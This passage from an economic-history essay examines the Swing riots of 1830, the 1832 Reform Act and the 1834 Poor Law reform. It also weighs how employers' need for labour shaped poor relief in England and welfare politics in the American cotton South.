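This doesn't mean that relief caused the riots, since idle winters in the grain counties would have raised both relief spending and discontent. Voth could also be right in a narrower sense, since relief that was generous by French standards might still have been too little for a family that had lost half its winter income. Testing his claim would require comparing parishes with similar machines but different levels of relief, which Caprettini and Voth did not do. They had figures on relief spending for only 1,251 parishes, all from 1803, and they say they lacked the data to control for discontent with the Poor Laws. Their results support the claim that displacement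 caused unrest, but they are not evidence that better welfare would have prevented it.

### Troops, trials and transportation

Local militias could not contain the riots, and troops eventually suppressed them. The Tories and the Whigs, the two main groups in Parliament, both supported using force. The Whigs took office in November 1830 and, according to the University of Warwick's *Captain Swing*, took a much more determined stance against the rioters than the Tories had. They set up special commissions in several southern counties, which were temporary courts to try rioters quickly. The Hampshire commission tried 300 men in December and sentenced 101 to death, though the authorities commuted all but three of the death sentences.

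Nationally, the Swing riots led to nearly 2,000 trials, 252 death sentences and 19 executions, according to the Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing*. Courts imprisoned 644 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia for terms of seven to fourteen years, with little hope of returning. Other counts differ slightly. Beckett, in *Swing riots*, gives 481 transported and more than 700 imprisoned, while Warwick gives 447 transported.

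Britain executed fewer Swing rioters than Luddites, although the Swing riots involved many more incidents. Most of those sentenced to death were spared, but hundreds of villages lost men who would probably never return. In the model, R was low because the labourers had no union or national leaders and the rising ended within months.

### How the Reform Act passed

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Many constituencies were small market towns where a local landowner effectively chose the members of Parliament, while most of the large industrial cities had no members. The Tories had governed since 1807 and opposed reform. When they could not agree on a new prime minister in November 1830, the Whig leader, Earl Grey, formed a government and proposed to give votes to more property owners and seats to the industrial cities. He told the House of Lords that his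 aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

The bill nearly failed several times. On 22 March 1831, the Commons approved it in principle by 302 votes to 301. Grey wanted a safer majority and asked the king for an election. The Whigs won the election, held between April and June, but the Lords rejected the bill that autumn. In May 1832, with the Lords still resisting a revised version, Grey offered to resign, and unrest broke out in the cities of the Midlands and the north. The Tory lords gave way after the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, which became law on 7 June.

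Aidt and Franck studied the 1831 election, which was close to a referendum on reform. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the Swing riots within 10 km and the share of seats won by pro-reform candidates (Whigs and Radicals). On average, that share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Each extra riot nearby was associated with a further 0.47 percentage points. The riots' estimated effect is 5.2 of the 13.7 points, or 38 percent of the rise, though Aidt and Franck describe it as about half.

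Constituencies near the riots may have differed in other ways, so Aidt and Franck also estimated the riots' effect from the way the rising spread. It began around Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the main roads as labourers saw or heard of others rioting, so walking time from Sevenoaks predicts how many riots a constituency experienced. By this estimate, each riot added 2.53 points to the reformers' share, more than enough to explain their whole gain. As with the threshing machines, the larger estimate is less secure, because places far from Sevenoaks are also far from the south-east as a whole, and distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicts the riots well once Aidt and Franck allow for latitude and longitude.

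The other checks are more persuasive. The Swing riots don't predict which constituencies elected Whigs in 1826 or in 1830, before the rising peaked, so the affected places were not already more favourable to reform. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831, so voters seem to have responded to nearby violence.

Aidt and Franck also considered whether voters were rewarding the Whigs for crushing the rising. The Whigs did better in counties where courts passed a larger share of harsh sentences, but worse in counties that had a special commission. The effect of the riots stayed about the same after accounting for both.

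### Why members of Parliament and voters reacted differently

In 2019, Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, got a different result for the Commons vote of March 1831. They compared what had happened in the constituencies and counties of 466 English members who voted. Members were more likely to support the bill if their constituents had sent petitions for reform. An extra 10,000 participants in large peaceful meetings for reform in a member's county raised the probability of his support by 2.5 percentage points. Rural violence made no measurable difference. Urban violence had an effect when considered separately, but not once they included petitions and peaceful agitation.

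Self-interest mattered too. The bill increased the number of county seats, and members who held county seats were 27 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The majority was a single vote, so any of these influences could have decided the outcome.

Aidt and Franck argue that both results can be true because members of Parliament and voters experienced the riots differently. Many members spent the winter away from the countryside, even if they owned estates there, and read about the riots in newspapers, while voters in market towns lived close to the unrest. They add that a reform has to pass several hurdles, and different pressures may matter at each.

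The studies also differ in method. The 2019 study compares members of the same party, so it can only detect what made members break with their party, as 45 English members did. The 2015 study measures which party won each seat. If fear of the labourers led voters to replace Tories with Whigs, the effect would appear in the election results but not in a comparison of how members of the same party voted in March. The 2019 study also counts rioters by county, which would obscure the effect of violence a few miles from a town.

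Neither study shows that the riots started the reform process. The Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform for years, and divisions among the Tories let them into office. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

### Votes for the middle class, troops for the labourers

The labourers did not get the vote. The 1832 Reform Act enfranchised men who occupied property worth £10 a year in the towns and better-off tenants in the counties. The English electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the population to 4–6 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the act as a concession to the threat of revolution, but it fits their basic model badly. In that model, giving the vote to only some of the excluded doesn't work as a promise of redistribution unless the poor become a majority of voters, because otherwise they still can't set taxes.

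Aidt and Franck's explanation is that voters feared an alliance between landless labourers and middle-class reformers. The labourers could burn hayricks but were unlikely to overthrow a government by themselves. They would have been far more dangerous with the reformers' money and organisations, such as the Birmingham Political Union. Giving votes to the middle class would satisfy the people most able to lead a revolution and isolate the labourers, who were much easier to repress alone than as part of a combined movement. The concession also carried little risk of heavy taxes on property, since shopkeepers and manufacturers were unlikely to vote for them.

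Reform may have made repression easier. The University of Warwick notes that the Whigs could count on wider public support against the rioters because they were willing to press for political change, the more popular cause outside farming districts. This also suggests a limit to the 1999 model, in which small concessions are dangerous because they make a government look weak. The Whigs made a small concession to the middle class while showing, through the special commissions, that they could use force.

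Other unrest in the period shows that a threat was not enough to win the vote. Governments met the Luddites and the Peterloo demonstrators with force and did not reform Parliament. The Chartists, who campaigned in the 1830s and 1840s for all men to have the vote, were much better organised than the Swing rioters, but Parliament did not widen the franchise again until 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson can answer that the danger was too small or repression too easy in those cases. But that answer could explain any refusal unless the danger is measured independently of the outcome. Aidt and Franck's method of counting riots near each constituency is a better test.

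An older theory, which Acemoglu and Robinson trace to the sociologist Barrington Moore, holds that the middle class drove the extension of the vote. It fits the 1832 reform at least as well as a theory based on the threat of revolt by the poor. On this view, the riots mattered mainly because they frightened existing voters into accepting what middle-class reformers already wanted.

The authorities mainly prosecuted the men who had lost their winter threshing work. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. Acemoglu and Robinson associate democracy with a large rise in taxes, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but this came too late for most of these men.

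## How employers' need for labour shaped relief

The English farmers who bought threshing machines were often the same people who decided on poor relief, and they had a practical reason to pay it. An employer gains from public support for idle workers if he will need them again and other taxpayers share the cost. If this is why workers get support, they should lose their employer's backing when a machine makes them permanently unnecessary. English farmers between 1780 and 1834 largely fit this pattern, but cotton planters in the American South blocked public welfare while they needed their workers and resisted it less once machines had replaced them.

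### Why English farmers wanted winter relief

English relief spending rose from about £1.5 million in 1776 to £7 million in 1821. Real spending per head grew by more than three-quarters, and no other country in western Europe saw such a rapid increase. Boyer (1990), in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law, 1750–1850*, argues that paying relief to able-bodied men was a rational choice by the farmers who dominated parish politics. Southern labourers had become poorer, but some of the extra money subsidised their employers.

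Rising wheat prices had led southern farmers to grow more grain, which needs many workers at harvest and few in January. As hand spinning and other cottage industries declined and some families lost land, households that once had several sources of income came to depend on a man's farm wages, which often stopped in winter.

Farmers still needed these men at harvest. In an article for Econlib, Boyer describes three ways to stop them from leaving. A farmer could hire a labourer by the year, or hire him only for the busy months at wages high enough to support his family all year. Either way, the farmer paid the full cost of keeping him. The third option was to hire him by the day and let the parish support him when there was no work.

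In an invented example, a labourer's family needs £30 a year, or it will leave for another farm or a town. Farmers can pay the full £30 themselves, or they can pay £20 in wages during the season and lay the man off for the winter, when the parish gives him the other £10 in relief. Labour-hiring farmers pay 60 percent of the poor rate, so they contribute £6 of the relief and the man costs them £26. Shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers pay the remaining £4. The family receives £30 either way, so the parish accounts show £10 more spending on the poor even though the poor are no better off.

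If the farmers lay the man off, they also lose whatever he would have produced in winter. In this example, they gain only if that work is worth less than £4. On a livestock farm it would usually be worth more, because animals need care all year. This fits Boyer's finding in *An Economic Model of the English Poor Law* that year-round employment was the norm in the livestock districts of the north and south-west, while winter lay-offs with relief became part of the normal terms of employment in the grain counties. A threshing machine would have made lay-offs more attractive, since it took over the main winter task.

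The decline of hand spinning fits the same calculation. Farmers did not need spinners, but they did need the spinners' husbands for the August harvest. If a family needed £30 a year to stay in the village and the wife earned £5 by spinning, the farmer had to provide only £25. When the mills took her work, relief allowed him to share the cost of replacing her £5 with other ratepayers. Farmers' need for the husbands' labour may therefore explain why parishes supported families that had lost their spinning income.

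The arrangement depended on farmers controlling the vestry without paying the whole poor rate. If they had paid all of it, they would have paid the full £10 of relief themselves. The unequal voting rules of 1782 and 1818 helped farmers control the vestry, eventually giving the largest property holders up to six votes each.

But the extra votes can't explain most of the growth in relief. Spending was already close to its peak in 1818, and real spending per head had grown by about 40 percent between 1750 and 1776, before either voting act. Farmers presumably dominated many vestries through wealth and local standing long before the law gave them more votes.

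The royal commission that investigated the Poor Law in 1832 complained in its report that relief let farmers dismiss and rehire men "according to their daily or even hourly want of them" while other people paid part of the wages. The commissioners thought this was shortsighted, because they expected men who could count on relief to become less skilled, diligent and honest, which would eventually reduce profits and rents.

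### Boyer's comparison of parishes

Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, tested this account by comparing southern parishes. He estimated three equations to explain differences in relief spending per head, labourers' annual wage income and unemployment, because these affect one another and a single equation would have been misleading. For example, unemployment raises relief spending, but the availability of relief may also encourage farmers to lay men off.

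Parishes spent more on relief where crops made farm work more seasonal, and where labour-hiring farmers had more political power because they made up a larger share of the ratepayers. Spending also varied with the amount of work in cottage industry and the distance from London. Distance probably mattered because farmers near the city had to compete with its wages. Boyer concludes that these results contradict the royal commission, which had blamed the relief system for much of the unemployment and low pay.

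The finding about farmers' power is hard to interpret. Where farmers made up most of the ratepayers, they had the most control over the vestry but the fewest other ratepayers to share the cost of relief, so relief saved them less on each labourer. Parishes with many labour-hiring farmers also had many labourers, and probably more people who needed relief whoever ran the vestry.

Boyer's main data come from the royal commission's survey of parishes. According to *The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries*, the people who replied usually held some position in the parish, such as farmer, vicar or overseer. Only one parish, Waterbeach in Cambridgeshire, had a labourer answer. Farmers who profited from relief had little reason to tell the commissioners, though clergymen who paid the poor rate might have been glad to report that farmers were profiting.

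### Towns without farmers also paid more in the south

Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, raise the most serious objection to Boyer's political explanation. If grain farmers were the reason southern parishes spent so much on relief, southern towns should not have spent much more than northern ones. Clark and Page compared annual relief spending per head in 1829–33 between parishes where less than 20% of men worked in agriculture and parishes where more than 80% did.

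| Region | Most urban parishes | Most rural parishes |
|---|---|---|
| South East | £0.78 | £1.18 |
| Midlands | £0.68 | £0.90 |
| North | £0.25 | £0.77 |
| South West | £0.35 | £0.65 |

Towns in the South East spent about three times as much per head on relief as towns in the North, although few of their ratepayers can have been grain farmers. Clark and Page suggest that regions had different "tastes" for welfare, which is close to Steven King's idea of local welfare cultures. Rural parishes spent more than towns in every region, which fits Boyer's account. But the gap between parishes and towns was widest in the North, where livestock farming should have given farmers the least reason to lay men off.

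The county figures also fit Boyer's case only loosely. Sussex spent the most on relief in 1802–03, but crops covered a smaller share of its land than the national average. Durham had more land under crops than Sussex and spent less than a third as much per head. Clark and Page compared 787 parishes and found that the share of a county's land under crops had no clear effect on relief once they allowed for region, wages and the number of farm workers. A county average is a poor measure of how seasonal work was in a particular village, so this result weakens Boyer's case but does not refute it.

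Farmers didn't have complete control over relief. *Agricultural Labourers and the Old Poor Law in Worcestershire 1790–1829* describes the usual rulers of a rural parish as the squire, the clergyman and the principal farmers. Anyone a parish refused could also appeal to a magistrate, who could order the parish to pay and set the amount. An overseer at Wellesbourne Mountford in Warwickshire reported that the magistrates ordered two shillings a week for each member of a family, regardless of character.

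A squire could gain from the farmers' scheme because tenants with lower labour costs could afford higher rents. A clergyman who lived on tithes, a charge on farm produce, paid poor rates on that income but had no large wage bill to reduce, so his support for relief more likely came from custom, charity or fear of disorder.

### What happened to rents when relief fell

Clark and Page used the sharp cuts in relief after 1834 to test whether relief had been replacing wages, comparing land rents before and after the cuts in 2,207 rural parishes. Rents should have risen by £1 for each £1 cut from the poor rate if relief had only moved money from property owners to the poor, and by more if it had also made labourers idle, as the royal commission believed.

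Boyer's theory predicts that rents would fall once relief was gone. To keep their workers, farmers would have to make up the lost relief themselves, without contributions from shopkeepers and clergymen. In the invented example, the labourer would again cost the farmers £30 instead of £26, leaving them less to spend on rent.

Clark and Page's main estimate is that rents rose by only £0.25 for each £1 cut from relief. They conclude that most of the relief cut had been a subsidy to wages. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about £0.39 to a rise of £0.89, so the estimate counts against a simple transfer without showing whether rents rose or fell. The estimate also depends on adjustments for county, population density, enclosure and the share of farm workers. Without them, the same method gives a rise of £1.04, almost exactly what a simple transfer would produce.

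The evidence on population is more precise. If relief had been keeping unneeded workers in the countryside, people should have left the parishes that cut it most. Clark and Page found no clear link between relief cuts and population change across 6,948 parishes, after allowing for the possibility that growing demand for labour both reduced relief and attracted people. This fits Boyer's view that farmers replaced lost relief with wages or winter work. As Clark and Page note, it also fits a system that mainly supported people too old or ill to work.

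Relief did reach working-age men in some places. In Ardleigh, a high-spending parish in Essex, at least 22 percent of men aged 15 to 59 received unemployment payments at some point in 1821. Boyer's account probably explains why such parishes supported men between seasons, and why they paid cash and stopped when farm work began, but it is less convincing about how much they spent.

Employers' need for labour also can't explain relief for people whom no farmer expected to hire again. In 1802–03, people over 60 or disabled made up about 9 percent of recipients in Sussex but 32 percent in Northumberland. Parishes had supported the old and disabled since the seventeenth century, well before winter lay-offs became common.

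### Bolton's landlords and the payment of rent

In the cotton town of Bolton, Lancashire, many members of the relief committee had a different interest in relief because they owned houses in the town. When the parish paid a poor tenant's rent, other ratepayers were subsidising landlords. Dryburgh (2003), in *'Individual, Illegal, and Unjust Purposes'*, studied about 2,000 applications to the committee between 1820 and 1825, and nearly 900 asked for help with rent.

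The committee was less generous with cash. Weekly payments averaged 2 shillings and 1 penny, while a survey of Lancashire weavers in 1833 put the minimum cost of living at 2 shillings and 6 pence per person. Dryburgh argues that self-interest explains the emphasis on rent. The committee's decisions support this only modestly, since it immediately granted 44 percent of requests for rent and 37.5 percent of requests for weekly cash. The emphasis on rent came mostly from what people asked for. They may have known that the committee preferred to pay rent, or rent may have been the one large bill they could not put off.

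The Poor Law Commissioners heard of similar behaviour in Wales, where cottage owners preferred tenants on relief to independent labourers because the parish paid the rent. An overseer in Dolgellau said rooms worth less than £1 a year were letting for up to £2.

The farmers and landlords who administered relief gave it in forms that suited them. Farmers who needed labour paid men to wait for the next season, and landlords who needed tenants paid the tenants' rent.

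### Why cotton planters opposed public welfare

Southern cotton planters also needed a large workforce that would stay until the harvest, but they fought public welfare instead of using it. Many of their workers were sharecroppers, tenants who paid for the use of land with part of the crop. In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, Alston and Ferrie (1993) argue that planters opposed welfare because they already gave workers credit, medical care, legal help and protection from violence, and expected loyal service in return.

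Planters valued loyalty because cotton workers were scattered across large fields and expensive to supervise. A worker who depended on the planter's goodwill had a reason to work hard unsupervised and to stay from one year to the next. Black workers especially needed a powerful white patron, because the courts and local officials did not protect their rights. Planters gained from this discrimination by the state because it made their own protection more valuable.

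A federal pension or unemployment benefit would have given workers some of this security without making them rely on the planter. Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, argue that this is why southern legislators resisted the welfare programmes of the 1930s. The same legislators warmly backed federal spending through the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, which supported crop prices, left control largely to local farm interests and gave the biggest planters the largest benefits.

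Southern legislators could do this because Congress gave committee chairmanships to the longest-serving members of the majority party. Southern Democrats kept their seats for a long time because their party faced little competition in the South, where most Black people could not vote. When John Nance Garner of Texas was about to become Speaker of the House in 1931, the seniority rule would have put southerners in charge of 30 of its 47 committees, according to Time's *Garner's House*. Time also reported that southerners still held most of the best committee posts after the 1934 elections, although about two-thirds of House Democrats came from the North and West.

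### The evidence from Congress

The Social Security Act of 1935 set up old-age insurance and unemployment insurance but excluded farm workers from both. The exclusion applied in every state, and Congress recorded no votes on it. A vote with southern members in favour and others against would have been the best evidence for Alston and Ferrie's argument. They rely instead on hearings, memoirs and the papers of the committee that drafted the bill. The committee's staff had written confidential reports on agriculture whose recommendations differed sharply from the final law.

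Farm workers may also have been excluded for practical reasons. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that including them would be difficult, partly because they had little contact with the tax system. Alston and Ferrie answer that employers could have bought stamps and stuck them in workers' books, as Britain required when it extended social insurance to agriculture in 1936. The problem was therefore solvable, but Morgenthau may still have been sincere. An article published by the Social Security Administration calls it misleading to blame the exclusion mainly on the racial motives of southern Democrats, and it treats Alston and Ferrie's explanation as a variation on that view.

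State-controlled programmes threatened planters less because southern governments could keep benefits low. In 1934, aid to mothers averaged $19.68 per recipient in the southern states that paid it, compared with $25.82 elsewhere, though the South's greater poverty may explain much of the difference. Eligibility rules show the link to farm labour more clearly. Louisiana and Georgia were among the first states to refuse aid to mothers whose children were seven or older if officials presumed the mothers could work in the fields.

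In their later book, Alston and Ferrie (1999) examine two more cases. The Farm Security Administration lent money to poor tenants and often pressed for better contracts with landlords. Southern members of Congress protested, and in 1943 they got its most threatening programmes cut. The second case, the bracero programme, brought temporary farm workers to the United States from 1942 to 1964, mostly from Mexico. Southern members supported it more than those from any other region, although only Arkansas and Texas received many of the workers. Alston and Ferrie argue that this was because Mexican workers on western farms gave southern workers fewer reasons to leave.

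In a review for the Independent Institute, the historian J. Morgan Kousser thinks the Farm Security Administration supports the book's argument better than the other cases do. He doubts that many sharecroppers would have left for migrant camps in California if the bracero programme had not existed. Even if planters feared such departures, they might simply have wanted to keep wages low. California's large farms also fought government efforts to help their workers, though they had no tradition of looking after them.

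To show that planters were protecting more than low wages, one would need to know how many workers received medical care or support in old age, and how much it was worth. Kousser thinks that probably nobody knows. The economist William Collins, who reviewed the book more favourably, agrees that paternalism is hard to measure and that strong statistical evidence is therefore lacking. The missing evidence matters less for explaining why states support displaced workers, since with either motive planters opposed public welfare because they needed the workers.

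### What changed when machines picked the cotton

After decades of work, engineers built a machine that could pick cotton as well as people could, and planters then needed far fewer workers. The owners of the Wilson plantation in Arkansas told Alston and Ferrie that they mechanised in virtually a single year in the early 1960s and cut their workforce from 10,000 to 100. These are rounded figures from a private conversation about one very large estate, but they illustrate how quickly a planter could lose interest in keeping workers loyal.

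Alston and Ferrie argue that southern members of Congress then let welfare programmes expand, in forms that suited their region's landowners. In 1964 Congress passed the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, which was central to President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Planters could now leave taxpayers to support poor and elderly workers.

The timing supports this argument in one respect. The Agricultural and Food Policy Center at Texas A&M University finds that southern dominance of the congressional agriculture committees peaked between 1955 and 1974. Southerners therefore still had considerable power to obstruct legislation when these laws passed, which suggests that some of them had become less willing to use it. Planters' politics also do not seem to have determined when the machine spread, since, according to Heinicke and Grove, southern social institutions did little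 to delay its adoption.

Other dates fit less well. Congress extended Social Security to farm workers in 1950, 1954 and 1956. As Kousser observes, all three extensions came before the cotton picker was in wide use, and Alston and Ferrie never explain why planters stopped defending that part of their system. Their 1993 article dates mechanisation to the 1950s, which would help explain the later extensions, but their book dates it to the late 1950s and early 1960s. Planters may have stopped resisting early because they expected the machine, but showing this would require letters or speeches from the time.

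Southern politics was also changing for other reasons. Nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Cities and suburbs were growing, so members of Congress depended less on planters. Time's *Turmoil in the House* reported that in January 1961 liberal Democrats, with President-elect Kennedy's unspoken support, were preparing to break the House Rules Committee's hold over their bills. The House voted to enlarge the committee later that month. Kousser accepts that mechanisation was important, but he wants evidence from the papers of members of Congress before calling it the main cause.

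### Control over relief mattered more than its cost

English farmers and southern planters both wanted workers who would stay and cost little, but they took opposite positions on public relief, largely because of who would control it. A vestry could give a man £10 in winter and stop paying when farmers needed him in spring. If Washington had sent pensions directly to sharecroppers, planters could not have stopped the payments at harvest time, and sharecroppers would have depended less on planters. Planters didn't object to federal money that local landowners distributed.

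English farmers could use relief to shift part of their wage bill onto shopkeepers. Federal support for elderly workers might have saved planters money too, but Alston and Ferrie argue that planters valued the loyalty they gained by supporting those workers themselves more than the saving.

Employers' need for labour therefore predicts who provides support, and on what terms, better than it predicts how much workers receive. Workers whom employers needed in Sussex received some of the highest public relief in Europe, while those in Mississippi received whatever their planter chose to give them, an amount nobody has measured.

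When employers stopped needing workers, this could also hurt or help the workers, depending on whether the employers had been funding relief or blocking it. An English farmer had no reason to keep paying poor rates for a man he would never rehire, while a planter who no longer needed pickers could stop keeping federal welfare away from them. Others still had to want welfare programmes and pay for them, and in the meantime the planter had also lost his reason to provide credit, medical care and protection himself.

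## Voters, taxpayers and the turn to the workhouse in 1834

A worker whom no employer needs can still get public support if enough voters want to pay for it. In England, the Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, but two years later the new Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which made relief harsher. This does not fit easily with many people's expectation that a wider franchise will bring more redistribution because poorer voters will vote to tax richer ones.

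Economists' standard version of the belief is a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981. In the model, everyone pays the same percentage of income in tax and the government shares the money out equally, so anyone with a below-average income gains. Suppose five people have yearly incomes of £20, £30, £40, £60 and £200, an average of £70. A 10 percent tax raises £35 and gives each of them £7, so even the person with £60 gains £1. The richest man will not introduce the tax while only he can vote, but the next three richest will outvote him and introduce it once they can vote too.

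English poor relief, by contrast, went only to people in need. Suppose the whole £35 goes to the person on £20. The three new voters now pay £6, £4 and £3 and get nothing back, so they have good reason to oppose the tax unless they fear becoming destitute. Giving them the vote could reduce relief if the rich man had been paying for it willingly to keep his workers or prevent riots.

### Whom the Reform Act added

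The new town voters of 1832 were mostly shopkeepers, master craftsmen and manufacturers, while many of the new county voters were tenant farmers. Most factory hands and handloom weavers got no vote, nor did farm labourers or women. To vote in a town under the new rules, a householder had to have paid the poor rate, the local tax that funded relief, and he lost his vote for the year if he had taken parish relief in the previous twelve months.

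### What the Royal Commission recommended

The government appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws in 1832. The economist Nassau Senior and the lawyer Edwin Chadwick wrote its report, which appeared in March 1834. According to Boyer, they recommended replacing the parish with larger districts called unions, creating a central commission to supervise them, and ending outdoor relief for able-bodied people and their families. The historian R. H. Tawney later described the report as "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical".

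The central principle of the 1834 reform was less eligibility ("eligible" meant desirable), which required relief to be less attractive than work. Officials could rarely tell whether an applicant had really looked for work, so under the workhouse test they offered every able-bodied applicant a place in the workhouse and assumed that anyone who refused could manage without help. The food could hardly be worse than a southern labourer's without starving the inmates, so workhouses deterred applicants through discipline, dull labour and the separation of husbands, wives and children.

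Confining people was expensive. Lindert (2013), in *Private Welfare and the Welfare State*, estimates that administration often took 25 percent of spending on indoor relief, because staff had to supervise the inmates and provide for all their needs. The workhouse therefore saved money only by deterring people from entering. For example, if outdoor relief cost 3 shillings a week per person and a workhouse place cost 5, outdoor relief for ten applicants would cost 30 shillings a week. The workhouse would be cheaper only if fewer than six of them entered.

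The test was also based on the assumption that labourers could find work. A man who had lost his winter threshing to a machine might refuse the workhouse out of dread, even if nobody would hire him. The report predicted that ending outdoor relief would eliminate unemployment, make labourers more productive and "induce the capitalist to give better wages". *The New Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market, 1834–1850* (Boyer 2009) concludes that abolishing outdoor relief did not raise labourers' living standards.

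### How far local unions followed the rules

The 1834 act left three Poor Law Commissioners in London to decide whether to ban outdoor relief, while an elected board of guardians ran each union of parishes. By 1839 most rural parishes belonged to a union that had built a workhouse or was building one. In the industrial north, the commissioners met strong opposition when they tried to set up unions in 1837, and several cities delayed the new system.

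The commissioners and the board that replaced them in 1847 then issued orders to selected unions:

- **1842:** able-bodied men could have outdoor relief only if the union set them to work. This order went to unions that had no workhouse or could not enforce the workhouse test.
- **1844:** able-bodied men and women could have no outdoor relief except in sickness or "sudden and urgent necessity".
- **1852:** the work requirement covered more of the people on outdoor relief.

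Michael Rose and Anne Digby argue that many unions evaded these orders and kept paying unemployed men. Karel Williams replies that the policy must have succeeded by 1850, because the number of able-bodied men on relief fell so far in the national statistics. Those statistics are hard to trust because of the exception for sickness, which let a board that wanted to help an unemployed labourer record him as ill. Unions housed only 12 to 15 percent of recipients in workhouses between 1841 and 1871, so the workhouse never became the normal form of relief.

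Spending still fell sharply. More than half of the fall in real spending per head between 1831 and 1841 had happened by March 1836, when few of the new workhouses can have been open. Cheap bread probably contributed to the fall. Guardians could also cut spending without confining anyone, by refusing applicants or paying them less.

### Economists, rioters and landowners

Historians have attributed the 1834 act to economists' ideas, fear after the Swing riots and the interests of the people who paid for relief.

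Thomas Malthus argued from 1798 that relief encouraged labourers to marry and have children they could not support, which increased the population without increasing the supply of food. David Ricardo largely agreed, and both wanted to abolish the Poor Law. Econlib's *Politics and Welfare* says that economists' worries about incentives came to dominate the debate and led to the reform. Their influence is clear in the commission's report, but it explains the timing of the reform less well. Parliament had made no such reform around 1820, when relief spending was at its highest and Ricardo sat in the Commons. The 1834 reform also kept the Poor Law, which both men had wanted to abolish.

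The riots fit the timing better, since the government appointed the commission about a year later. They had also broken out in counties that spent heavily on relief, which weakened the old argument that relief kept the peace. But fear can just as easily lead a government to spend more on relief, and the cuts came only once the danger had passed, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict.

Chapman (2020), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, emphasises that landowners wanted to regain control of relief after decades of rising costs, and that the new boards gave them this control. Property owners could now cast up to six votes as owners and six more as occupiers. Magistrates, who were typically landowners, sat on the boards without election, and only people with substantial property could stand for election. Voters signed their ballot papers at home, so a landlord could find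 out how his tenants had voted. Boyer agrees that the act weakened the farmers who had used relief to hold down their wage bills, and thinks this helps to explain the fall in spending. Landowners also expected lower poor rates to raise their rents, although Clark and Page's estimates leave it unclear whether this happened.

The new voters' influence is harder to show. The bill passed by large majorities in a Parliament still full of landowners, and an unreformed Parliament might have passed it too. Each parish paid for its own poor, so a Manchester shopkeeper saved nothing when Sussex cut relief. The farmers who had gained the vote in the counties stood to lose their wage subsidy.

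The most plausible explanation is that the riots prompted an inquiry, economists supplied its arguments, and landowners made sure they would control the result.

### Relief in Britain and on the Continent

The case that the new voters mattered rests mainly on a comparison over a longer period. *Poor relief before the Welfare State* (Lindert 1998) compares English relief with that of continental countries between 1780 and 1880. Richer countries gave the poor a larger share of national income than poorer ones did, but the share did not rise as countries grew richer, and in England and the Low Countries it fell. Lindert's *Social spending and the welfare state* later extended the figures, which show public social spending, excluding education, as a percentage of GDP. A dash means there is no estimate.

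| Year | Britain | Netherlands | France | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.66 | 1.30 | – | – | – |
| 1830 | 2.00 | – | 0.63 | – | 0.02 |
| 1840 | 1.12 | – | 0.46 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850 | 1.07 | 1.38 | – | – | 0.40 |
| 1880 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1910 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 1930 | 2.69 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 4.96 | 2.60 |
| 1950 | 10.90 | 6.90 | 11.30 | 14.80 | 8.70 |

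England's lead over the Continent in poor relief was large only between about 1795 and 1834, when landowners controlled Parliament and labour-hiring farmers controlled many vestries. Lindert suggests that people who gained the vote in the nineteenth century may have had stronger reasons to oppose tax-funded relief than the old elite had. Shopkeepers paid the poor rate and got little for it, while landowners in grain counties might lose labourers or face riots if relief stopped. Lindert also gives weight to the chance that labourers without votes would leave or stop cooperating, which gave the old elite another reason to fund relief.

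The figures fit this suggestion only roughly. Britain's share had already dropped from 2.66 to 2.00 percent before the Reform Act. Most of that drop probably came from growth in national income, since real spending per head fell by only about 5 percent between 1821 and 1831. Spending itself collapsed after 1834, but under rules that favoured landowners, so the timing cannot separate the landowners' influence from the shopkeepers'. The steep Dutch fall between 1850 and 1880 may be partly an artefact, because the estimates from 1880 onwards come from a different compilation.

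The table also leaves out charity. Lindert considers it negligible, at less than 0.4 percent of national income in England and probably under half a percent in Catholic countries. Rijpma and Bavel (2015), in *How important were formalized charity and social spending*, counted all kinds of organised relief in England, Italy and the Netherlands from 1400 to 1850 and found that it reached up to 3 percent of GDP. If charitable foundations provided much of that on the Continent, England differed more in who paid for relief than in how much the poor received.

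### Losing the vote by taking relief

The sociologist T. H. Marshall argued in 1949 that Europeans won civil rights first, then the vote, and finally social rights such as unemployment benefit. Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen (2021), in *Suffering from Suffrage*, reject this order for countries that had state-funded relief long before mass democracy. From case studies of England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they conclude that the main effect of extending the vote in such countries was to reduce social spending. Governments cut spending partly by making people who took relief give up civil and political rights.

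In England this rule applied to elections for guardians as well as for Parliament, so nobody who had received relief in the past year could vote for the board that granted it. Denmark's constitution of 1849 and the North German election law of 1869 contained similar rules, and Norway adopted one in 1898 when it gave all men the vote. *Suffrage, Capital, and Welfare* (Cottrell-Sundevall and Kristjánsdóttir 2024) collects studies of such economic restrictions on voting in ten countries. Some of these restrictions remained after suffrage had supposedly become universal.

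Disqualification could remove many of the people most likely to vote for generous relief. The historian Lynn Lees estimates that about 10 percent of the English population received relief in a typical year between 1850 and 1870, and up to 25 percent over three years. Many of them were women or children, who had no vote to lose, so these figures overstate the effect on the electorate. The rule also gave men who had the vote a reason not to apply. A worker displaced by a machine would lose his say over relief if he turned to it when his savings ran out.

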